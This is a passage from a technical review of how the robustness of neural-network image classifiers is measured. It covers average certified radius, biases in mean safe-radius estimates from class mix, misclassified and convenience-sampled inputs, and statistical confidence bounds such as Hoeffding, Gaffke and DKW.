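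The ACR also depends on the noise level σ, which affects both the smoothed classifier's decisions and the largest radius that the program can certify. In the table above, the ACR of Gaussian training rises from 0.486 to 0.562 and then falls to 0.534 as σ increases. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same pattern, with a peak between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, and attributes the fall to decision regions that shrink and eventually vanish under heavy noise. An ACR is therefore hard to interpret without σ, N and α.

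### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, since the newer methods raised certified accuracy at large radii. They object that the average certified radius hides what happened to accuracy at small radii, and they propose two replacements for it.

They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all values of σ at each radius, provided that every paper uses the same N and α. On CIFAR-10, their own method reaches 76.6% at radius 0 with σ = 0.25, and 16.1% at radius 2.5 with σ = 1.0. The resulting curve shows what a training method can do if the developer knows which radius matters. It does not describe any single classifier, because the σ = 1.0 classifier gets only 42.0% of the images right.

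If N and α vary, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 copies per image. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for other values of N and α without running the network again. For example, with 100 copies per image, α = 0.01 and σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least about 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the number of copies were unlimited. On the curve for their method, 31.6% of the test images meet the 0.81 requirement, and this is the expected certified accuracy.

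One classifier is better than another for every budget if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it labels at least as large a share of images correctly with p above that threshold. In many pairs of classifiers, neither is better for every budget. At σ = 0.5, the new method with the record ACR was the worst of the seven methods compared for values of p below 0.75.

### Practice since the criticism

There appears to be no published rebuttal, and researchers still report ACR. A few months after the conference, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claimed the best results so far in both certified accuracy and ACR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

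Several later papers report certified accuracy at chosen radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods at six radii, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the share of images that are correctly classified and have a certified radius above each of several thresholds. These examples are too few to show whether the criticism changed how researchers report results, and some already preferred certified accuracy before 2025.

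Three of the four critics, Sun, Mao and Vechev, also worked on the trade-off between small and large radii in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Their method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image and another to label the image with that amount of noise. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, because both answers must stay the same. Their main comparisons give certified accuracy at each radius. On CIFAR-10 the combined classifier reached 57.5% at a radius of 0.25 and 3.1% at 2.5, against 54.8% and 2.3% for the best earlier method that varies the noise. In a further experiment they combined several existing models, using one from the 2025 study of ACR's flaws for large radii.

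The average certified radius also appears under other names. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies smoothing to a network that predicts angles, and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 10 degrees. It compares methods using, for each one, the noise level that maximises the area under the certified accuracy curve, which is the average certified radius. In that paper, "ACR" stands for absolute certified accuracy, a share of inputs at one radius, so its ACR values are not comparable with those in the tables above.

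## How the choice of test inputs moves the estimate

A classifier's mean safe radius depends on the test inputs as well as the classifier, because some images lie much further from the decision boundary than others. Choosing different images, or treating misclassified ones differently, can change the mean and even change which of two classifiers has the higher mean.

### The mix of classes

If class k makes up a share wₖ of the test set and its images have a mean safe radius of mₖ, the overall mean for K classes is

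m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K.

The table shows an invented example with two classes.

| Classifier | Class 1 | Class 2 | Mean if half the images are class 1 | Mean if a quarter are class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If w is the share of test images in class 1, A's mean is 0.02 + 0.08w, so A has the larger mean only when w is above 37.5%. A classifier with the larger mean in every class also has the larger overall mean, whatever the class shares, provided the evaluator uses the same shares for both classifiers.

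Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of each class, but the inputs a classifier receives in use rarely do. If an evaluator publishes the mean safe radius for each class, readers can recompute the overall mean for their own mix of classes without more verification. The same calculation works for other groupings, such as photographs taken by day and by night.

### How much classes differ

In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues ran a complete verifier on three conventionally trained MNIST networks, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. Within a network, about four-fifths of the pairs of digits had significantly different distributions of safe radii. They also found that one network can be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit, so changing the mix of digits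 in the test set could reverse the networks' ranking by mean safe radius.

Robust accuracy varies between classes too. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the largest gap between classes in adversarially trained networks is 6 percentage points on MNIST, 40 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and three similar datasets, and up to 80 on ImageNet. Classes can differ in robustness even when a classifier labels them about equally well. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example with three such classes, one of which lies much closer to the decision boundary than the others.

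*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) gives class averages for 17 CIFAR-10 models. These are averages of a scaled confidence margin called the GREAT Score, not of safe radii, but they combine in the same way as average safe radii. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Since the models were trained differently, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data, in which cats and dogs look alike.

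Two of these models change places when the mix changes:

| Model | Automobile | Cat | Dog | Average of other seven | Overall, equal shares | Overall, twice as many automobiles, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag_Proxy | 0.277 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.274 | 0.232 | 0.210 |
| Rony2019 | 0.370 | 0.096 | 0.129 | 0.232 | 0.222 | 0.217 |

Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and see a tension between robustness and fairness. But a gap tends to grow when all the scores grow. Their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is lower for the higher-scoring models. It ranges from 0.10 to 0.15 for the five highest-scoring models and from 0.19 to 0.33 for the five lowest.

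### Misclassified inputs

The mean measures different things depending on how misclassified inputs are treated. Ruan and colleagues include them, so their mean measures how stable the classifier's answers are, whether right or wrong. Bosman and colleagues exclude them and measure only how stable the correct answers are. The average certified radius assigns them a radius of zero, which combines accuracy and robustness in one number.

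Suppose model C classifies 60% of the inputs correctly, with a mean radius of 0.10 on those inputs, and model D classifies 95% correctly, with a mean of 0.08. The result for the first treatment also depends on the radii of the misclassified inputs, so the table shows two cases.

| Treatment of misclassified inputs | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Count them as zero | 0.060 | 0.076 |
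| Keep them, if their mean radius is 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.0775 |
| Keep them, if their mean radius is 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.0785 |

C leads if the evaluator drops the inputs it misclassifies and trails if the evaluator counts their radii as zero. If the evaluator keeps their measured radii, C's position depends on how far those inputs can be perturbed before its wrong predictions change.

D could even be the better model on every image. Suppose D has a radius of 0.11 on each image that C gets right, where C has 0.10, and about 0.029 on another 35% of the test set, which C gets wrong. D's mean over its correct answers is still 0.08, because it includes difficult images that C's mean leaves out.

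Adversarially trained versions of one MNIST network, relu_4_1024, show the same effect in verified radii. Bosman and colleagues recorded a mean lower bound of 0.290 after training with projected gradient descent and 0.223 after training with the fast gradient sign method. The first mean is 30% higher, but it covers only the 77 of 100 test images that the network classified correctly, while the second covers all 100. Counting the other 23 images as zero lowers the first mean to 0.223, the same as the second.

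Leaving misclassified images out of the mean can also raise it when the classifier gets worse. If three correctly classified images have radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, their mean is 0.05. If the classifier then mislabels the first image, the mean over correct answers rises to 0.07. Counting the mistake as a radius of zero instead lowers the mean to about 0.047.

If misclassified inputs are given a radius of zero, the mean over the test set equals the accuracy multiplied by the mean over correctly classified inputs. A reader who has the accuracy and either mean can therefore calculate the other. A mean that includes the actual radii of misclassified inputs takes extra computation, because those radii must also be found.

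Counting misclassified inputs as having zero radius makes sense when comparing classifiers for practical use, where a stable wrong answer has no benefit. However, a low mean may then come from either many errors or small radii. Bosman, Münz and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their distributions, but say that the radius of such an image is essentially zero and that robust accuracy should take it into account.

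When two models classify different images correctly, a common remedy is to compare them only on the images both get right. This makes the comparison fair for those images, but it discards the images that only the more accurate model gets right. Adding a third model can also shrink the shared set and change the first two models' means, even though those models are the same.

### Inputs chosen for convenience

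Verification is slow, so evaluators often use a small part of a test set. Bosman and colleagues followed earlier work in using the first 100 images of each MNIST set, although they describe the training images as random in an appendix. The first images in a file are a random sample only if someone has shuffled the file.

The first 5,000 images in MNIST's test file are cleaner and easier to read than the last 5,000, so the first 100 all come from the easier half. Those 100 also include 15 sevens but only two eights. The network relu_4_1024 is least accurate on eights, classifying 83% of them correctly over the whole test set. It classified 97 of the first 100 test images correctly, compared with 94.1% of all test images.

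A larger sample changed the comparison of two networks. On the first 100 training images, net led relu_4_1024 by 100% to 93% in robust accuracy at ε = 0.012. With about 1,000 images and equal numbers of each digit, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found 94.8% for net and 93.9% for relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04, relu_4_1024's lead grew from 17 percentage points to 31.5. The different mix of digits and chance may each explain part of these changes.

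The 400 further training images that Bosman and colleagues tested on five networks allow a more direct check.

| Network | Mean, first 100 images | Mean, 400 further images |
|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.028 |

The means changed by at most 0.005, or about 7%. This change is small compared with the gap between the three more robust networks and the other two, but large compared with the differences among those three, and relu_9_200 fell from joint first to third.

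A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the two sets of radii for any of the five networks. With samples of 100 and 400, however, the test detects a difference only if the two cumulative curves are at least about 15 percentage points apart at some radius. The result therefore rules out large differences, but not smaller ones that would still change the ranking of similar networks.

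Keeping only the images that a verifier can solve also selects the sample. These images tend to have a proof or an adversarial example that is easy to find, and their radii may differ from the rest. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with projected gradient descent, the verifier solved only 18 of the 47 correctly classified test images. Their recorded radii averaged 0.006. If the other 29 could have any radius from 0 to 0.4, the top of the search range, the mean over all 47 could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.25.

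If the verifier solves different images for each of two networks, comparing their mean safe radii is also a problem because the means are over different sets. The same problem arises when each mean includes only the images that network classifies correctly.

### Training images and test images

Training can move the decision boundary away from the training images, so radii on those images may be larger than on new ones. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test radii for any of their 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. They suggest that the distribution of radii on training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness.

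The reported means give some reason for doubt. The mean was higher on the training images than on the test images for ten networks, and equal to three decimal places for the other two. On average, the test mean was about 7% lower. With about 100 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference only if the cumulative distribution curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart at some point, so it could easily miss a difference of this size.

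The 12 comparisons are not independent, because every network was tested on the same images. If the 100 training images were slightly easier than the 100 test images, most of the networks would have a higher mean on the training images even if training on them had no effect.

The larger samples in the preliminary study help distinguish between these explanations. With about 1,000 images in each set, training and test radii differed significantly for net but not for the other two networks. The published p-values for single digits show significant differences in eight of 30 combinations of digit and network. If there were no real differences, a test at the 5% level would find one or two on average. Training and test radii are therefore similar for these networks, but one cannot be substituted for the other.

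The difference between training and test estimates also depends on how mistakes are counted. In the study by Bosman and colleagues, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network classified 97.5% of training images correctly but only 65% of test images. If its correctly classified images had the same mean radius in both sets, counting mistakes as zero would make the training mean 1.5 times the test mean. Leaving mistakes out would make the two means equal.

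### One test set for several networks

Evaluators usually test all their networks on the same images. This helps only if images that are robust for one network tend to be robust for another. Bosman and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks rank the images by radius in exactly the same order and 0 if the rankings show no tendency to agree or reverse. They included only images that both networks classified correctly.

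The correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. On training images it ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 and tended to be higher for networks with similar architectures. For some pairs it was much lower on test images. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, it was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images.

A positive correlation makes a shared test set better for comparing networks. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, both means rise and part of the error cancels in the difference. For two networks with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, correlation ρ and n randomly drawn images, the variance of the difference between the means is

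(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.39, this is 39% less than with a separate test set of n images for each network. (The formula uses the ordinary correlation, which may differ somewhat from the rank correlation.)

Testing networks on the same images can cancel error in the difference between their mean safe radii, but not in the means themselves. If the shared images are easier than those the networks encounter in use, every network's mean is too high, and agreement between networks does not reveal the error. A shared set can also favour one network if its mix of classes suits that network.

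The correlations are too weak for one network's radii to substitute for another's. On test images, the radii of net and relu_4_1024 had a correlation of only 0.13. If an evaluator built a "difficult" test set from the images with the smallest radii for net, net would look fragile, but the set would be close to an ordinary selection for relu_4_1024. Choosing images before looking at the radii avoids this bias.

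### Changes in the input distribution

If only the mix of classes changes after deployment, the weighted sum above gives the new mean safe radius when the new class shares are used as weights. If the images within each class change, the old class means may no longer apply.

Changing a test image by a distance d changes its safe radius by at most d. If the classifier gives both versions the same label, any adversarial example for one is at most d further away from the other. If it gives them different labels, each version is an adversarial example for the other, so both radii are at most d. For example, if a test set has a mean safe radius of 0.05 in L∞ distance and no pixel changes by more than 0.02, the new mean will be between 0.03 and 0.07.

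This limit also holds if misclassified inputs count as having a radius of zero, as long as the true labels stay the same. It fails if the evaluator excludes those inputs. For example, two correctly classified images with radii of 0.001 and 0.099 have a mean radius of 0.05. Shifting the first image by 0.002 could move it across the decision boundary, which would leave only the second and nearly double the mean.

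A new camera or different lighting can change pixels by far more than a typical safe radius, and then the effect on the estimate can only be found by measuring it. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including blurred digits, pure black-and-white digits and photographs with stronger colours. Robust accuracy was generally higher on variants whose classes were further apart. The distance between a class and the rest was averaged over the 10% of its images closest to any other class. This distance was much larger for black-and-white digits than for ordinary ones, and it grew steadily as colours became stronger. The one exception was ordinary MNIST, which had a smaller distance than one blurred version but slightly higher robust accuracy.

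*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) tests the effect of the image source more directly by comparing the same 17 CIFAR-10 models on the real test set and on 500 images from a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into new images resembling its training data. It runs AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks, on both sets with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

All 17 models had higher robust accuracy on the generated images than on the real test set, by between 5 and 14 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of images. The best model on the real test set, at 82.3%, came sixth on the generated images. The two best models on the generated images were trained on images from another generative model, which may have helped them.

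### Test inputs from a generative model

An evaluator can independently draw as many test images as they want from a generative model, so the sampling assumption behind a statistical guarantee holds exactly. But the guarantee then applies to the generator's distribution, and it applies to real inputs only to the extent that their distribution matches the generator's.

The GREAT Score of Li and colleagues is an average over such images. The evaluator asks the generator for an image of a given class, runs the classifier once and computes

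√(π/2) × max(confidence in the right label − highest confidence in any other label, 0).

Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so an image's score is at most about 1.25. A misclassified image scores zero. Li and colleagues present the expected score as a certified lower bound on the mean L2 safe radius over the generator's distribution, where a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero.

GREAT Score cannot be a lower bound on the mean safe radius for every classifier. On the images of vertical and horizontal lines that Fawzi and colleagues used, a linear classifier is always right, but every image has a safe radius of 0.005. If the classifier gives its chosen label a confidence of 1 and the other a confidence of 0, the GREAT Score for a generator of these images is 1.25, which is 250 times the true mean.

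The problem arises because a classifier can become more confident without changing any of its answers. Li and colleagues adjust a "temperature", a constant that rescales the outputs before the program turns them into confidences. This changes no labels, and so no safe radii, but it raised the score of one CIFAR-10 model from 0.507 to 1.216. In the figures from Shah and colleagues, a similar adjustment raises Sehwag_Proxy from 0.232 to 0.290 and Rony2019 from 0.222 to 0.324, which reverses their order.

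Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 generated images with attack distances for one robustly trained model, and every score was lower. As with CLEVER, however, a score below the attack distance may still exceed the safe radius. The GREAT Score is better understood as a measure of average confidence, which can be useful for ranking models. Before any adjustment, its ranking of the 17 models had a correlation of 0.66 with their ranking by robust accuracy on the real test set. The correlation rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues chose the temperature to match attack distances on generated images.

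Computing the score was roughly 800 to 2,000 times as fast as running AutoAttack. The score needs only a classifier's output confidences, so Li and colleagues could assess six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 500 generated faces for each of four groups. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. Another classifier supplied the "correct" genders, so its errors count against the services.

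An evaluator who uses a generator of this kind also has to choose the mix of faces. The service DeepFace scored 0.763 on faces with glasses and 0.969 on faces without, while Luxand scored 0.673 and 1.010. DeepFace leads by 0.866 to 0.842 if half the faces have glasses, but Luxand leads by 0.976 to 0.948 if one in ten does. The generator can produce either mix, so the evaluator has to know which one matches the people who will use the service.

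Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, perturb the random numbers fed into an image generator rather than the pixels of the generated images. They call a classifier robust if, for each class, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every generator input within ε of a randomly drawn one produces a correctly classified image.

The perturbed images are still outputs of the generator, so they may look more realistic than images with altered pixels. But ε now measures the change in the generator's random numbers, not the change in the image. If one generator's images change twice as fast as another's when the random numbers change, the same ε allows twice as large a change in the image. So results from two generators are not directly comparable, and neither gives a mean safe radius in pixel values.

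Fijalkow and Gupta wanted to check this property tens of thousands of times, but one check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes for a medium-sized network. At a minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week. They instead measured accuracy on generated digits, using one generator trained on ordinary MNIST images and another trained on a larger set that included rotated, slanted and shifted digits.

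| Classifier | Real test set | Ordinary generator | Generator with altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on altered digits | 99.90% | 97.84% | 95.2% |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |
| Small, standard training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
| Trained by defensive distillation | 99.17% | 99.64% | 94.78% |

Of the eight networks tested, the most accurate on the real test set was the least accurate on the ordinary generator's images, and the least accurate on the real test set was the most accurate on those images. These figures are accuracies, not safe radii, but differences in accuracy directly affect a mean safe radius that counts mistakes as zero.

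Some generated images also have no clear right answer. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four were rubbish or identified wrongly. Most differences between classifiers on the ordinary generator's images were smaller than this 4%, so defective images could affect the ranking.

To see how much the generator matters, Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators in the same way on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half. The two gave nearly the same results for every classifier, which suggests that the exact training images matter little, though generators of the same design could share the same faults. Changing the kind of training images mattered much more. Every network's accuracy was 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points lower on digits from the generator trained with altered images.

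Li and colleagues compared six generators on CIFAR-10. Those with higher Inception Scores, a common measure of image quality, produced model rankings closer to the ranking on the real test set. An evaluator who picks a generator because its ranking is close to the real one still treats the real test set as the standard, even where that set is unrepresentative.

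## What random sampling allows one to infer

If an evaluator draws the test inputs at random, they can calculate a margin of error for the mean safe radius. With 100 inputs, the margin that needs the fewest assumptions can be as large as the mean. The evaluator can also use the sample to put an upper bound on the share of inputs in the population that have a small safe radius, but this bound is never zero.

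### A margin of error for the population mean

The simplest calculation makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator draws the n inputs independently from the input distribution.
2. The network is fixed before the draw. Nobody trained it on these inputs or chose it because it did well on them.
3. No safe radius exceeds a known cap B. An evaluator can ensure this by counting every larger radius as B, and the result then describes the mean of the capped radii.

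Let m be the sample mean and μ the population mean. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the probability that they differ by t or more:

P(|m − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/B²).

To prove it, let s be any positive number. If m exceeds μ by at least t, then exp(s Σ(rᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(snt). The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Because the draws are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, each at most exp(s²B²/8) because every radius lies between 0 and B. The probability that m exceeds μ by at least t is therefore at most exp(−snt + ns²B²/8). This is smallest at s = 4t/B², where it equals exp(−2nt²/B²). The same bound holds for the probability that m is below μ by at least t, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

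Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability α and solving for t gives the margin

t = B √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

Bosman and colleagues searched for radii up to 0.4. With B = 0.4 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.054 for 100 inputs and 0.0054 for 10,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs. The 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks in their main experiment had mean radii between 0.027 and 0.068, so a margin of 0.054 is too wide to give a useful estimate of those means. At the experiment's average of 3.5 processor hours per image, 10,000 images would take one processor about four years.

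The second assumption fails if someone tests 20 networks on the same sample and reports only the best. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing α by 20, so that all 20 intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. For 100 inputs, this raises the margin from 0.054 to 0.073. No such correction exists for a sample from the wrong distribution, such as an unrepresentative test set, and adding more inputs from that distribution only narrows the interval around the wrong mean.

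### Narrower intervals

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread, with half the radii at 0 and half at B. Real radii usually vary less. The usual approximate interval uses the observed standard deviation s instead:

m ± 1.96 s/√n.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a large sample is roughly normally distributed. For small samples the approximation can be poor. Suppose 99% of inputs have a radius of 0.01 and the rest have a radius of 0.4, so the population mean is 0.0139. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none with radius 0.4. In that case the sample standard deviation is zero, and the interval contains only 0.01, which is below the population mean.

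Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, describe this as the traditional choice between unrealistic assumptions and loose intervals. Several methods now offer a compromise. One is the empirical Bernstein interval, which uses the sample variance but adds a term in case it is lower than the true variance. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that putting the sample variance into a formula meant for the true variance would not always give a valid interval.

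Another interval comes from a 2005 conjecture by the statistician Norbert Gaffke. To find its upper limit, a program appends B to the list of n radii, gives the n + 1 values random weights that sum to 1, and computes the weighted average. It repeats this with many sets of weights and takes the value that 97.5% of the averages fall below. For the lower limit, it appends 0 instead of B and takes the value that 2.5% of the averages fall below. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that the underlying test is valid for every sample size. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), Ming, Ramdas and colleagues then proved that the interval becomes as narrow as the approximate one as n grows. In their simulations, it was always the shortest of the guaranteed intervals they compared.

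The table applies these methods to the MNIST network net_256x6, whose 97 recorded radii had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. It treats the 97 images as a random sample of those the network classifies correctly. The last column assumes the same standard deviation. Gaffke's limits are estimates, because calculating the exact ones requires every individual radius.

| Method | 95% interval, 97 images | Margin, 10,000 images |
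|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.016 to 0.126 | 0.0054 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.018 to 0.124 | 0.0014 |
| Gaffke | about 0.06 to 0.09 | about 0.0007 |
| Normal approximation | 0.064 to 0.078 | 0.0007 |

At this sample size, the empirical Bernstein interval is barely narrower than Hoeffding's, because its extra term depends on B and shrinks only as 1/n. Gaffke's interval gives most of the precision of the approximation and keeps the guarantee.

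To compare two networks on the same images, the evaluator can apply any of these methods to the difference between the two radii of each image. These differences lie between −B and B, which doubles Hoeffding's margin to 0.109 for 100 images. The normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.008 if each network's radii have a standard deviation of 0.035 and the correlation between the two networks' radii is 0.39, the average that Bosman and colleagues found on test images. Even with this optimistic method, 100 images are too few to rank networks with means of 0.072 and 0.071.

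### Why the radius needs a cap

Suppose a random sample of 100 inputs has a mean safe radius of 0.05, and radii have no upper bound. One input in 10,000 might have a radius of M. A sample of 100 would miss all such inputs 99% of the time, yet they add M/10,000 to the population mean. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no finite upper limit on the population mean computed from the sample is reliable for every possible distribution.

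Bahadur and Savage proved a general theorem of this kind in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version for values that are unbounded in both directions, where the mean has no useful upper or lower confidence limit. A safe radius cannot be negative, so only the upper limit is ruled out. Gaffke's lower limit needs no cap, because it is computed by adding 0 to the sample rather than B. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) also develops tests of a mean that assume only that the values are non-negative.

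Other assumptions can replace the cap. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals for unbounded variables that are valid at every sample size, provided the distribution's moments (averages of powers of the variable) satisfy certain limits. The sample alone cannot confirm that the moments satisfy these limits, because extreme values that violate them could be too rare to appear in the sample.

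For images, the range of valid brightness values usually provides a cap. On MNIST, no finite safe radius exceeds 1 in L∞ distance or 28 in L2 distance. A smaller cap gives a smaller margin, but the mean then ignores differences between radii above the cap. In randomized smoothing, the cap depends on the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, no certified radius exceeds about 1.9, so Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 test images is 0.026.

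### When each radius is itself uncertain

The margins so far assume exact radii. If the evaluator has only lower and upper bounds on each radius, with sample averages l and u, a sampling margin of t gives an interval from l − t to u + t.

Bosman and colleagues recorded bounds for one convolutional MNIST network that put the mean safe radius of the test images between about 0.127 and 0.143. If those images were 100 random draws, the 95% Hoeffding interval for the population mean would run from 0.073 to 0.197. With 10,000 images and equally tight bounds, it would run from about 0.122 to 0.148. More images could never make the interval narrower than the 0.016 gap between the average lower and upper bounds, which only better verification or better attacks can reduce.

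Certified radii from randomized smoothing add another source of error, because each one has a probability of up to 0.001 of exceeding the true safe radius. Even if every such error were as large as the cap of 1.9, these errors would raise the expected average by at most 0.001 × 1.9, or about 0.002. Subtracting both this amount and the sampling margin from the average certified radius gives a valid lower limit on the population mean.

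### The whole curve of radii

A random sample also gives an error margin for the curve S(r), the share of inputs whose safe radius exceeds r. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every r at once. If Sₙ is the curve for the sample and S the curve for the input distribution, then

P(the largest gap between Sₙ and S exceeds t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With 95% confidence, the share of randomly sampled inputs whose safe radius exceeds a given threshold is within 0.136 of the true share for 100 inputs, and within 0.0136 for 10,000. This bound holds for all thresholds at once, with or without a cap on the radius. If 90 of 100 inputs have a radius above 0.03, for example, the true share is between 76% and 100%. If the evaluator chose 0.03 before seeing the data, they can instead use an exact interval for a single proportion, which runs from 82% to 95%.

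The mean is the area under this curve, so an error band around the curve also limits the mean. A band that extends 0.136 above and below the curve, over radii from 0 to 0.4, allows an error in the area of 0.136 × 0.4 = 0.054, which equals Hoeffding's margin. But a share must lie between 0 and 1, and cutting off the parts of the band outside that range shortens the interval. T. W. Anderson proposed this in 1969, and *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proves that his interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. For example, if all 100 radii are 0.05, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.104 and Anderson's from 0.043 to 0.098. Phan and colleagues later found a bound that is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample.

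### When none of the tested inputs fails

The error band has the same height everywhere, so it is imprecise for the smallest radii, where a direct calculation does better. An input fails at ε if its safe radius is ε or less. Let p be the share of the distribution that fails. The probability that n random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 inputs, this is 5% when p is 2.95%, so if none of them fails, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the distribution fails. For n inputs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that fewer than one input in a million fails takes about three million tests without a failure.

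An input counts as a pass only if a verifier proved it safe at ε. If the verifier ran out of time on one of the 100 inputs, that input might fail, so the limit rises from 3.0% to 4.7%.

The same limit applies at the smallest radius in the sample, even though the evaluator doesn't know that radius in advance. If the smallest of 100 exact radii is 0.011, then with 95% confidence at most 3% of inputs from the distribution have a radius below 0.011.

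A random sample cannot establish a positive lower bound on the smallest radius in the whole distribution. Even if all 100 tested inputs have large radii, one input in 10,000 could have a radius of almost zero, and a random sample of 100 would contain no such input 99% of the time.

### Two meanings of failure probability

Several methods estimate the probability of failure instead of a mean radius, but their definitions of failure differ. In the calculation above, an input fails if any perturbation up to ε changes its label. Other methods draw a random perturbation as well as a random input, and count a failure only if that perturbation causes an error.

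The probability that a random perturbation changes a random image's label can be far smaller than the probability that a random image has an adversarial example within ε. Suppose one in a million of the permitted perturbations of each image changes its label. Then a random perturbation of a random image has a one in a million chance of changing the label, even though every image has an adversarial example within ε.

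Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued for a probability of the second kind. They considered worst-case definitions too strong for systems that face no attacker, since a very unlikely perturbation may not matter. They call a network probabilistically robust if, when two random inputs are close together, their outputs are also close with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a probability and not a perturbation size. Their proposed algorithm first identifies regions of inputs that might violate the property and then samples mainly there, because ordinary sampling would rarely reach those regions.

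Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to definitions that count an input as robust if the share of its perturbations that fail is small enough. Whether an input meets that condition has to be estimated by sampling, so the final claim is about the probability that an input's failure probability is small enough, with a separate threshold for each probability. They propose a single quantity with an exact hypothesis test instead.

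### gRoMA

The tool gRoMA estimates a probability of the second kind for one class at a time. Levy and colleagues define its target as the probability that a random perturbation of a random input from the class changes the network's confidence in that class by less than a set amount. The tool draws images of the class and skips any that the network misclassifies. For each of the others, it runs an earlier algorithm, RoMA, which Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe as follows:

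1. The program applies many random perturbations of size up to ε to the image.
2. For each perturbed image, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. It tests whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, and rescales them if they do not.
4. From the fitted normal distribution, it calculates the probability that the confidence in a wrong label crosses a chosen threshold.

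gRoMA averages the resulting scores over the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the error. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks whose internals are secret.

Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters and an accuracy of 93.7%. They used 100 images per class and an ε of 0.04, and testing each class took less than 21 minutes. Aeroplanes had the highest score, 99.91%, while cats and ships had the lowest, 99.52%. They set the error tolerance at 5% and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every class. They conclude that the classes differ significantly and that aeroplanes are by far the most robust.

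The stated tolerance is too wide to support that ranking. The best and worst scores differ by only 0.39 percentage points, and an error of up to 5 points could easily reverse their order. For ships, the estimated failure rate is 0.48%, but a true rate of 5.4% would still be within the tolerance.

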